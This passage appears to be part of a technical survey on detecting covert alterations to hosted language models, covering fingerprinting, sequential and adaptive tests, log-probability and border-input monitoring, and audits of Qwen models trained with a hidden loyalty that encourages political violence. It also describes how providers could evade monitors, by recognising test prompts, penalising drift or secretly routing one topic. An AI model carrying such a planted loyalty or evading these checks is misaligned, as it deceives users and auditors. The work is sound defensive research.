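Sequential evidence also helps a customer who checks a provider's model every few hours. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* with Stability Monitor, a system that doesn't need anyone to name a behavior. It sends 800 short requests, repeating a fixed set of prompts, and converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. Together, these vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint.

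To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

2 × (average distance between answers from different fingerprints) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

If the two distributions match, the distance between them is zero apart from sampling noise. The monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling each prompt's answers between the two fingerprints.

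E-values, the single-step version of e-processes, combine the evidence over time. They are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. One standard conversion turns a p-value *p* into 1 / (2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. If the comparisons are independent, the monitor can multiply their e-values, so two p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25. But Leshin and colleagues compare every new fingerprint with the same baseline until they detect a change. If that baseline happens to be unusual, all the later p-values tend to be low, and multiplying the e-values would overstate the evidence.

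In tests on a locally hosted model, the monitor detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms in these tests. On live endpoints serving the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered an alert, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's creator, appeared completely stable. The provider Parasail confirmed that an alert in December followed a hardware switch after a machine failed.

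A narrow alteration can escape detection if none of the fixed prompts concerns the altered topic and the other answers stay the same. The monitor would also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a biased second paragraph. Even if one prompt concerns the topic, summing the distances over all prompts dilutes its signal, as pooling does.

### The search for a rare biased coin

The bag of coins that illustrated the choice between breadth and depth also models steering. In *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012) study a player who knows *s* and the chance of heads for each kind of coin, and who wants to be confident enough that a particular coin is biased.

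The best strategy is simple. For each coin, the player calculates how much likelier its results are if it is biased than if it is ordinary. A coin with no flips has a ratio of 1. The player always flips the coin with the highest ratio, and stops when that ratio reaches

(1 − *s*)(1 − η) / (*s*η)

where η is the permitted chance that the chosen coin is ordinary. Chandrasekaran and Karp prove that no other strategy has a lower expected number of further flips, whatever the results so far.

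A defender with 1,000 equally likely topics can use the same rule. Suppose the base rate is known to be 5% on every topic, and the alteration raises it to 55% on one of them. An unflagged answer lowers a topic's ratio to 0.47, so the defender moves on to another topic. A flagged answer raises it to 11, so the defender asks about the same topic again. The defender spends about 1.25 queries on average on an unaltered topic before moving on. On the first visit to the altered topic, the defender stays with it 52% of the time, and otherwise returns to it after going through the rest.

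The defender can treat this as betting a tenth of a cent on each topic. The total reaches $20 when one topic's ratio reaches 20,000, so reporting a difference at that point keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The search takes about 1,800 queries on average, and 80% of searches end within about 2,800. The fixed test with known base rates needs 13,000 queries for 80% power. If the defender asks about every topic in turn but still stops early, the average is about 11,000, so most of the saving comes from choosing which topic to ask about next.

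The 2,800 queries are not far above the adaptive lower bound of 1,900 for the same error rates. If the model is unaltered, the search could continue indefinitely, so the defender has to set a query limit in advance and accept some chance of missing an alteration.

### What adaptivity removes and what remains

An adaptive defender avoids most of the extra queries that correcting for 1,000 tests would require, because only the few topics whose early answers look suspicious need enough queries to rule out chance.

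Jamieson and colleagues compare the fixed and adaptive strategies under different assumptions about what the player knows. The table gives their upper bounds on the expected number of flips, leaving out constant factors.

| What the player knows | Flips per coin | Expected total flips |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and both chances of heads | Same for every coin | log(1/(*s*η)) / (*sd*²) |
| *s* and both chances of heads | Adaptive | (1/*s* + log(1/(*s*η))) / *d*² |
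| *s* only | Adaptive | log(log(1/*d*²)/η) / (*sd*²) |
| Both chances of heads only | Adaptive | log(log(1/*s*)/η) / (*sd*²) |
| None of these | Adaptive | log(1/(*sd*²)) × log(log(1/(*sd*²))/η) / (*sd*²) |

When the player knows *s* and the chances of heads, adaptivity removes the factor log(1/*s*) from the main term. That factor is about 7 for *s* = 0.001, similar to the saving in the example. A strategy that flips every coin the same number of times provably cannot avoid this factor, even with the best choice of that number. A player who knows neither *s* nor the chances of heads needs more flips, by a similar logarithmic factor.

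The factor 1/*s* appears in every row. Like the adaptive bound for *K* topics, a lower bound reproduced from earlier work by Malloy and others shows that no strategy can remove it. A defender looking for a topic half as large therefore needs about twice as many queries.

A defender has to allow for an unaltered model, but the bag problem seems to assume that biased coins exist. Jamieson and colleagues show that a strategy for the bag problem can still limit false alarms. If it finds a biased coin with probability at least 1 − η for every possible *s* and every pair of chances, it has at most an η chance of naming a coin when all the coins are ordinary.

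In newer work, Sandoval and colleagues study a tester who chooses among several data sources, one or more of which may differ from the null hypothesis. They prove that choosing sources based on earlier results doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because under the null each bet is fair whichever source it concerns. Their algorithm estimates how quickly betting on each source would increase the tester's wealth, and favors sources that are promising or still uncertain. Its expected stopping time matches that of a tester who knew the best source from the start.

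That match holds only as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, when confirming the difference takes far more queries than finding it. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 1,000 topics, finding the difference takes far more queries than confirming it. A defender who knows the topic needs about 4 queries on average, and one who has to find it needs about 1,800.

*Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) extends the approach to a tester who samples from two unknown distributions at each source, which is closer to the defender's position when the base rates are unknown. The tester gradually concentrates on the source where the two distributions are easiest to tell apart, but must also sample the others to find it.

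### Auditing unknown subgroups

A defender may not have a list of topics at all. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let an auditor choose any group of prompts at each step, as long as it makes up at least a minimum share of all prompts. They test two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null hypothesis is that every such group meets a minimum score, such as 83% accuracy. Rejecting it shows that the model has a failure somewhere.
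- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget and keep sampling from failing groups afterward. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The auditor bets against the model by picking a group and predicting that the model will score below the minimum there. If the minimum is 83% and the auditor bets on 63%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.37 / 0.17, or about 2.2. Four wrong answers in a row turn $1 into $22, enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the minimum. The auditor can also adjust the predicted score as answers arrive, and can divide the stake among different starting times so that losses from an early learning period don't ruin a bet that later succeeds.

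Passing the model takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject the auditor's null hypothesis more often than the test's false-alarm rate before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found no failure so far might still find one later.

The first experiment used a simulated system that answered difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset and had been made worse at chemistry. An automated auditor learned from each scored answer which questions the system was likely to get wrong, then sampled those more often. It found the failures more reliably than strategies fixed in advance. An auditor that already knew the failing group could finish in 15 to 25 observations. The weaker auditors often passed the faulty system. Those verdicts accurately reported what the audits had found, but they could easily mislead a reader about the system itself.

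The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers matched human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor sampled the less accurate categories much more often, even though it did not see the categories.

A passed audit certifies that the system has no failing group above the minimum size only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any such group, and only as the budget grows without limit. In both experiments the minimum was 5% of prompts, fifty times the topic share in the running example. With *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, even the pooled test needs only about 1,500 random prompts per model.

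Learning where failures occur is also much harder when the altered topic is small. In the running example, only about one in 92 flagged answers from random prompts comes from that topic, so an auditor who learned from those answers would mostly learn where the base model already shows the behavior. Comparing the two models on each group would correct for this, but the auditor would still need several flagged answers from the topic to notice a pattern.

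An auditor can also choose the wrong prompts by trusting an automatic judge too much. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies how to decide whether an update changed a model's average accuracy when human labels are expensive. A common approach is to label mostly the prompts where the judge is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, this approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it almost never checked confident predictions and had to bet cautiously in case one was badly wrong. The paper's method makes the chance of checking each prompt at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction.

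That precaution makes sense for a defender too, since a judge may be confident that nothing has changed on the topic somebody altered. But the method targets the average over all prompts. An alteration that lowered accuracy by 50 points on one prompt in a thousand would lower the average by only 0.05 points, which most developers would treat as negligible.

### Using answers to find new topics

The 1/*s* limit assumes that answers about one topic reveal nothing about the others. If the model responds similarly to related topics, or can describe its own restrictions, a search can use fewer queries.

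*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) searches for topics that models find difficult. Sampling every topic even once can require too many samples, so one version of its search estimates a topic's difficulty from topics with similar keywords and skips it if those neighbors are all easy. This could help a defender if an alteration also weakly affected neighboring topics. If the alteration affected only its own topic, the neighbors would look normal and the search might skip the altered topic.

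*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead gets the topics from the model itself. Its crawler prompts the model to list sensitive topics, using a technique that makes it more likely to do so, and then asks for topics related to each new one. The model can list topics that it does not refuse to discuss, so the crawler tests each candidate with six requests and counts it as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them.

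The crawler was tested on Tulu 3 8B, whose public training data covers 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 83%. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler's advantage on this model was small.

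It was much larger on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Simply asking the model missed the topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as protests and human rights, but the crawler found them. A search that works on one model may therefore fail on another that has learned not to mention its restrictions.

One of their results closely resembles the defender's problem. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship, and the new model had passed a fixed set of test questions. The crawler found that an 8-bit version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, still refused to discuss ten groups of topics, none of which the full-precision version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the 8-bit version, and the company later fixed the problem.

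The crawler detects only refusals, and most major providers do not offer the feature it requires. A defender could run it on both models and compare the lists of refused topics, but a topic might be missing from one list only because the crawler failed to find it. Every topic on only one list therefore needs a direct test on both models, with fresh prompts.

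## Detecting a change from prompts outside the topic

A search for the altered topic cannot succeed until at least one prompt is about that topic. But if the alteration has side effects on other topics, any prompt may reveal it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, nearly always has such side effects. Tests for them can work with very few queries, in one case ten requests per model for a single token each, but they show only that a model has changed.

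### Why training on one topic changes answers on others

Training a model to praise a politician slightly moves many of the weights that it also uses to answer questions about cooking.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for a single training step. If the step trains the model to give answer *y* to prompt *x*, the log-probabilities of its answers to another prompt *x*′ change by approximately

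−η × A(*x*′) × K(*x*′, *x*) × G(*x*, *y*)

The learning rate η sets the step size. G describes which way the token scores on *x* must move to reduce the training error, and A converts changes in the scores on *x*′ into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how much a weight change that moves the scores on one prompt also moves the scores on the other.

A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this works. Suppose its score for praising the politician is 3*u* + *v*, and its score for recommending butter in a recipe is *u* − 2*v*. The most efficient way to raise the politics score is to move *u* three times as far as *v*. Raising *u* by 0.03 and *v* by 0.01 adds 0.10 to the politics score and 0.01 to the butter score. If the butter score were *u* − 3*v*, the two changes would cancel and it would stay the same. In a model with billions of shared weights, an exact cancellation on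 every unrelated prompt is very unlikely.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that K stayed fairly stable while a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits. If the same holds for language models, a model's output on a prompt will probably keep shifting once it has shifted in the first few training steps. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the internal activations of language models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The training shifted activations on unrelated test prompts in directions moderately to highly similar to the shifts on the training prompts.

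Almost every random prompt is off-topic, so side effects outside the topic make a change easier to sample. The number of queries the defender needs then depends mainly on the size of the side effect and hardly at all on the topic share *s*.

### Comparing whole texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect side effects from text alone. They collect several answers to each prompt from both models and check whether answers from the same model resemble each other more than answers from different models do. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

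MMD = (average similarity within the base model's answers) + (average similarity within the suspect model's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two models' answers)

Statisticians call the similarity function a kernel. Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token:

k(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

Suppose each answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no", and the base model answers "yes" 70% of the time while the suspect model does so 60% of the time. Two base answers match with probability 0.58, two suspect answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.54. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. For longer answers, the MMD is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models' probabilities for that token at that position.

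The tester can get a p-value by drawing pairs of samples from the base model alone and counting how often their discrepancy is at least as large as the observed one. Alternatively, the tester can shuffle the observed answers between the two models, which needs no extra queries but may reduce the test's power somewhat.

The Hamming kernel gives partial credit for answers that match in some places. Tests that count only identical answers, like the closeness test of Chan and colleagues, get little information here, because ten 50-token answers rarely include the same text twice. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the answers from one token to 50, the Hamming test kept its statistical power better than any competing test.

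The Hamming kernel also misses some differences entirely. Suppose the base model answers "raise tariffs" half the time and "cut taxes" the other half, while the suspect model answers "raise taxes" half the time and "cut tariffs" the other half. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

In the main experiment, models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The altered versions of five Llama and Mistral models either stored their weights less precisely or added a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. With an average of ten continuations per prompt, or 250 per model, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. But power varied widely. The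 test always caught a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but caught the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

The fine-tuning experiment is closer to the defender's problem. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code with a small learning rate, then compared it with the original on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test already had more than 50% power. Training on other Wikipedia text was easier to detect, but the code training had also changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. Gao and colleagues concluded that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text.

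The choice of off-topic prompts still matters. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models and flagged 11 that differed from the weights Meta had published. For Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B, the test detected a difference with general instructions but not with Wikipedia text or programming problems. For Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected a difference with every set of prompts except Wikipedia text. A defender who used only one set of prompts could have missed either difference.

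### Reading log-probabilities

Text is an inefficient way to measure a small shift. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a token's probability from 50% to 49%. A defender who sees only which token the model picks needs about 39,000 answers per model to detect this with 80% power. With log-probability access, the defender reads about −0.693 from one model and −0.713 from the other, and needs only enough repetitions to average out server noise.

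Chauvin and colleagues built log-probability tracking on this advantage. The test has four steps:

1. Send the same short prompt to both models several times, requesting one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, fill in the lowest log-probability on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the replies from each model.
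4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.

Shuffling the replies between the models then gives a p-value.

To measure how small a change the test can detect, the researchers created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 real chatbot conversations, with one conversation per training step. Others have some weights set to zero or random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

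They report each test's AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots a test's power against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. If two altered comparisons score 3 and 5 and two unaltered ones score 1 and 4, the altered score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

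With ten replies per model, the average AUC was 0.915 for log-probability tracking, 0.878 for a comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and 0.670 for the Hamming test. The gap between log-probability tracking and the algebra questions is within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year costs $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the Hamming test. These prices cover one sample per prompt each hour, so collecting ten replies takes ten hours.

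The prompt in these tests was the single letter "x". A 33-token prompt raised the AUC by only about one percentage point. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess anything about the altered topic, provided the alteration changed the weights enough.

That condition explains the test's weakest results, which came from LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify them. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA changes. In one model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

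These results may make LoRA look harder to detect than it usually is, because TinyChange used the same very low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for both methods. Someone installing a new behavior with LoRA would normally use a much higher rate. TinyChange also measures sensitivity to small changes rather than narrow ones, because its training data were ordinary conversations and nobody tried to keep the model's other answers the same.

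### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from text by choosing prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. They call these prompts border inputs.

Their analysis starts from a signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights:

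SNR² = hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h / T²

Here h is the direction in which the weights move and J describes how the token scores respond, so Jh is the change in the scores. T is the temperature. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of a random token draw, and it makes the expression a variance that measures how unevenly the scores change across tokens, weighted by each token's probability. The number of samples needed for a given power is proportional to 1/SNR².

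If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula becomes

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) × (change in the gap between their scores)² / T²

Lowering the temperature makes 1/T² larger, which helps the defender. But if one token is more likely than the other, a lower temperature also pushes *p* toward 1, and the ratio falls to zero because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows. If the tokens are exactly tied, *p* stays at one half at every temperature and the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition.

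The table shows the probability of the first token before and after a change that raises its score by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied | First token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

For the tied tokens, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 630,000 samples per model at temperature 1 but only about 66 at temperature 0.01.

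Exact ties would almost never happen if scores could take any value, but they occur in practice because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues look for ties by sending one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeping any prompt that produces more than one first token. If two tokens are exactly tied, both appear within three tries 75% of the time. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests.

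In the theoretical version of the test, the defender records the set of first tokens in a reference sample, samples again later, and reports a change if the two sets differ. When a change breaks a tie between two tokens, the model starts to produce only one of them in response to the prompt. The chance of missing this after *n* reference samples is at most 1 in 2ⁿ. Chauvin and colleagues use Le Cam's method to prove that no test for this kind of change can do better by more than a constant factor.

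False alarms are the harder problem when the later sample is small. Three draws from an unbroken tie give the same token every time with probability 25%. A defender who treated three identical draws as a sign of change would get at least one false alarm across five prompts 76% of the time. Ten draws per prompt would reduce the false alarm rate for each prompt from 25% to 0.2%. The experiments used only three draws on each of five prompts, so Chauvin and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the reference and later samples, averaged it over the prompts, and set a threshold on the average.

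They tested this on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. At 15 requests an hour, which cost $2.20 a year, the test had an AUC of 0.9. The best competing test that used only text reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For models that had received a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, that would correspond to detecting about 48% of such models, not 87%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Repeated checks would raise the detection rate.

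Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one case the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Two more may have been similar substitutions of a DeepSeek model. The other five have no known explanation, so the trial does not show how many of the eight detections were correct.

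The method works better for comparing an endpoint with its own past than for comparing two hosts. If a prompt was a border input for a model at one provider, its odds of being one for the same model at another provider were only 2.4 times those of other prompts. Differences in hardware, software or numerical precision can probably break a tie even when no one has tampered with the model. A defender who finds border inputs on a trusted copy of the base model and then tests a copy hosted elsewhere could easily get a false alarm.

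### How much evidence ordinary text contains

Nobody tried to hide the side effects in these experiments, but Lamerton and Roger (2026) limited theirs in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They used LoRA to train three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme actions, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician. The models were supposed to do this only for users who already held extreme views, and did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

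During training, Lamerton and Roger penalized the models for drifting from the base model on ordinary WildChat conversations. The remaining drift, measured as KL divergence on held-out WildChat conversations, averaged about 0.004 nats per token for the two larger models. A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural, so this corresponds to an average likelihood ratio of about 1.004 per token.

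Evidence this weak adds up quickly over a text. As *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Someone who knew both models' probabilities could multiply the likelihood ratios token by token. To favor the right model by 1,000 to 1, the logarithms have to add up to ln 1,000, or 6.9, which takes on average

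6.9 / 0.004 ≈ 1,700 tokens

That is about six answers of 300 tokens each, and none of them has to mention politics. The next table gives the same calculation for each model. The last three rows are versions of the 7B model for which Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with much more harmless data.

| Model | KL divergence per token (nats) | Average tokens for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0019 | 3,600 |
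| 7B | 0.0043 | 1,600 |
| 32B | 0.0040 | 1,700 |
| 7B, 12.5% loyalty data | 0.0206 | 340 |
| 7B, 6.25% loyalty data | 0.0238 | 290 |
| 7B, 3.125% loyalty data | 0.0239 | 290 |

Diluting the loyalty data made the models drift more on ordinary text, perhaps because the extra harmless conversations were themselves additional training.

A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is a strict standard. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the same well-informed tester would need only about 770 tokens at 0.004 nats per token.

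The calculation involves two approximations. First, Lamerton and Roger averaged the log-likelihood ratio over the base model's probabilities, whereas the evidence in a suspect model's text depends on an average over the suspect model's probabilities. This makes little difference for small changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that smooth measures of this kind agree to second order, up to a constant factor, and the factor is 1 for the two directions of the KL divergence. Second, they measured the drift on existing WildChat text, the kind of text on which they had penalized it. The drift could be larger on other kinds of prompts or in the suspect model's own answers.

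A defender who cannot see the suspect model's probabilities needs more data, because they don't know which tokens have become more likely. For example, the defender might repeat one prompt and sort the first tokens of the answers into about 100 kinds. If the drift at that position is also 0.004 nats and the defender knows the base model's probabilities exactly, a chi-squared test needs about 5,000 answers for 80% power. If the defender has to estimate those probabilities from an equally large sample, the test needs about 10,000 answers from each model. Both numbers are far larger than 770 tokens but far smaller than the 3 million queries per model that pooling takes in the running example, and they do not grow as the altered topic gets smaller.

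Lamerton and Roger did not try any of these two-sample tests. Their output-only audits tested for the loyalty itself and mostly failed to detect it. It is therefore unclear whether log-probability tracking or border inputs would flag their models, although the measured drift suggests that they would with a large enough sample.

Attackers can reduce the drift further. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change's strength. An attacker who halves the drift in the model's scores therefore makes the defender collect four times as much text. To raise the text needed from 1,700 tokens to the length of 3 million answers, the attacker would have to shrink the drift roughly 700-fold.

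Without such a penalty, side effects can be much larger. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a model for another purpose using two methods and measured the drift at the first token of replies to ordinary WildChat prompts. The drift averaged 1.35 nats for one method and 2.44 for the other, hundreds of times the drift in the loyalty models. At that level, three to five replies would be enough to detect the change with odds of 1,000 to 1. The models with the larger drift also answered at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, so a user would have noticed the damage without a statistical test.

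### What an alarm leaves open

An off-topic test uses prompts unrelated to the alteration, so its result doesn't show what the alteration does. The change from "yes" to "no" on a border input looks the same whether somebody planted a secret loyalty or fixed a spelling bug. To find out, the defender has to search for the topic or, if they have access, examine the model's internal activations.

Harmless changes can also trigger these tests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it picks each option. With five such questions and 250 requests, they could usually detect that a reseller had substituted one of 16 models for another, for less than five cents. But configuration changes, such as a different system prompt, sometimes triggered the test when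 the model was the same. They state that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added search tools or other changes to the service.

Most real alerts will therefore have causes other than tampering. In their log-probability monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If somebody tampered with one endpoint in 1,000 each year, and the test caught every case, only about one alert in 860 would be due to tampering. Alerts are more useful when the model should not have changed, for example when a provider promises to serve a fixed version or hosts a model with published weights. They are of no use when the suspect model is an announced update, because the defender already knows the two models differ.

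Chauvin and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could evade the test by recognizing the monitoring prompts and either answering them with the original model or returning old log-probabilities. The letter "x" is an especially easy prompt to recognize. An attacker who fine-tunes the model could also penalize drift on known test prompts during training. The defender can make both tactics harder by using varied prompts and keeping them secret, at a somewhat higher cost.

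Some alterations have no side effects to detect. An instruction about one topic in the system prompt probably shifts the log-probabilities of other answers a little, because the model reads it before every question. A provider can avoid even this by adding the instruction only when a filter detects the topic. Routing, in which software decides which model answers each request, has the same result. Miao and colleagues write the distribution of a routed service's answers to prompt *x* as

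(1 − π(*x*)) × (original model's distribution) + π(*x*) × (substitute model's distribution)

where π(*x*) is the probability that the prompt goes to the substitute. If π(*x*) is zero for every off-topic prompt, the off-topic answers have exactly the same distribution as before. Claude Fable 5 openly does something similar with requests about building cutting-edge language models. If a provider did this secretly, with a perfectly accurate filter, the limits that depend on hitting the topic would apply in full, however closely the defender analyzed the answers to everything else.

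## Output-only audits of models with a planted narrow behavior

Prompts unrelated to an alteration can reveal that a model was changed, but not what the change does. To learn that from text alone, an auditor has to get the model to display the behavior or describe it. Several groups have tried this on models with planted behaviors, so they could check the auditor's answer.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

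Lamerton and Roger audited the three Qwen 2.5 models that they had made loyal to a particular politician. They wrote prompts for five levels of knowledge, from the bare idea that models can have hidden objectives to a full description of the loyalty. At each level they tried five techniques:

- **Interrogation:** ask the model whom it is secretly loyal to.
- **Assistant prefill:** write the first words of the model's answer, such as the start of a confession, and let the model continue.
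- **Scratchpad prefill:** do the same inside what looks like the model's private notes.
- **Base-model generation:** give the model a sentence to complete, without the usual chat format.
- **Model-completed user turns:** let the model write the user's next messages as well as its own.

All five techniques give the auditor only text, but the last four need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, for 30 answers per model, level and technique. An answer counted as a detection only if it connected the right politician with both extreme users and encouragement of extreme acts.

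The table adds up the five techniques, so each cell shows detections out of 150 answers.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Each base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Also which users set off the loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 7 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
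| 5. Everything | 7 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

Auditors who knew which users to imitate but not the name the model favored found nothing. The best single result was 17% for auditors who knew only the name, from interrogating the 7B model, and 33% for those with full knowledge, from interrogating the 32B model.

These low rates are more useful to a defender who can compare two models than to an auditor who wants a confession. If the two models were identical, the chance that all the level 4 detections would come from the suspect model would be 1 in 128 for the 1.5B model, 1 in 32 for the 7B and 1 in 512 for the 32B. A defender who knew the politician's name could therefore have told each pair apart with 150 answers per model.

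Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model generates scenarios and tests another in long conversations. They ran 20 audits for each model and level. The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for worrying behavior were about the same for the loyal models as for the base models.

When Petri had full knowledge, it played angry supporters of the politician, and the loyalty appeared in 40% of audits of the 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B and 40% for the 32B. But the 1.5B base model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so for the 1.5B model on these prompts, the base rate *b* was 0.7 and the measured on-topic effect *d* was −0.3. A small model that goes along with many extreme requests will seem loyal to whichever politician the auditor names.

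Twenty audits are also too few to reliably detect moderate differences. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 20% base rate with 80% power takes about 36 audits of each model.

Another way to rule out general compliance is to change the name and keep everything else the same. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the five techniques on the 7B model, they got detections in 18% of 50 answers for the favored politician and 4% to 8% for each of four others. That gap is suggestive but small for the sample, since Fisher's exact test gives p-values between 0.05 and 0.23 when the favored politician is compared with each alternative. The contrast was much sharper in the scripted conversations they had written to match the loyalty's conditions, where the models encouraged extreme acts about 70% of the time for the favored politician and at most once in 100 conversations for others.

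### Too few queries, or the wrong prompts

Zero detections in 30 answers are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, by the bound for clean runs. This limit is optimistic because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be ten and the limit would be 26%. Pooling the techniques gives zero detections in 150 answers, for a limit of 2.0%, or 5.8% if only the 50 different prompts count.

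The zeros have two possible explanations. The prompts may have been able to trigger the loyalty, but only rarely, so more answers to the same prompts would eventually have revealed it. Or they may have been off-topic, in which case no number of repeats would have revealed it.

The results mostly support the second explanation. A prompt that worked as well as the scripted conversations would have failed three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, so it is very unlikely that many of the ten prompts worked that well. Knowing the politician's name also raised the detection rate without requiring more answers.

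The strongest evidence comes from three other versions of the 7B model, whose loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of the scripted conversations. Petri was given full details of this loyalty but triggered it in 0, 3 and 0 of the 20 audits run on each version. If Petri's conversations had worked as well as the scripted ones, the chance of 20 failures in 20 audits would have been less than one in ten million. Even an auditor with a correct description of the topic can write prompts that fail to trigger the loyalty.

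Each of the three main models gave no detections in 450 answers to the original prompts at levels 1 to 3, but could still have a detection rate of up to about 0.7% on them. Even so, a defender with more queries available would do better to write new prompts than to repeat these.

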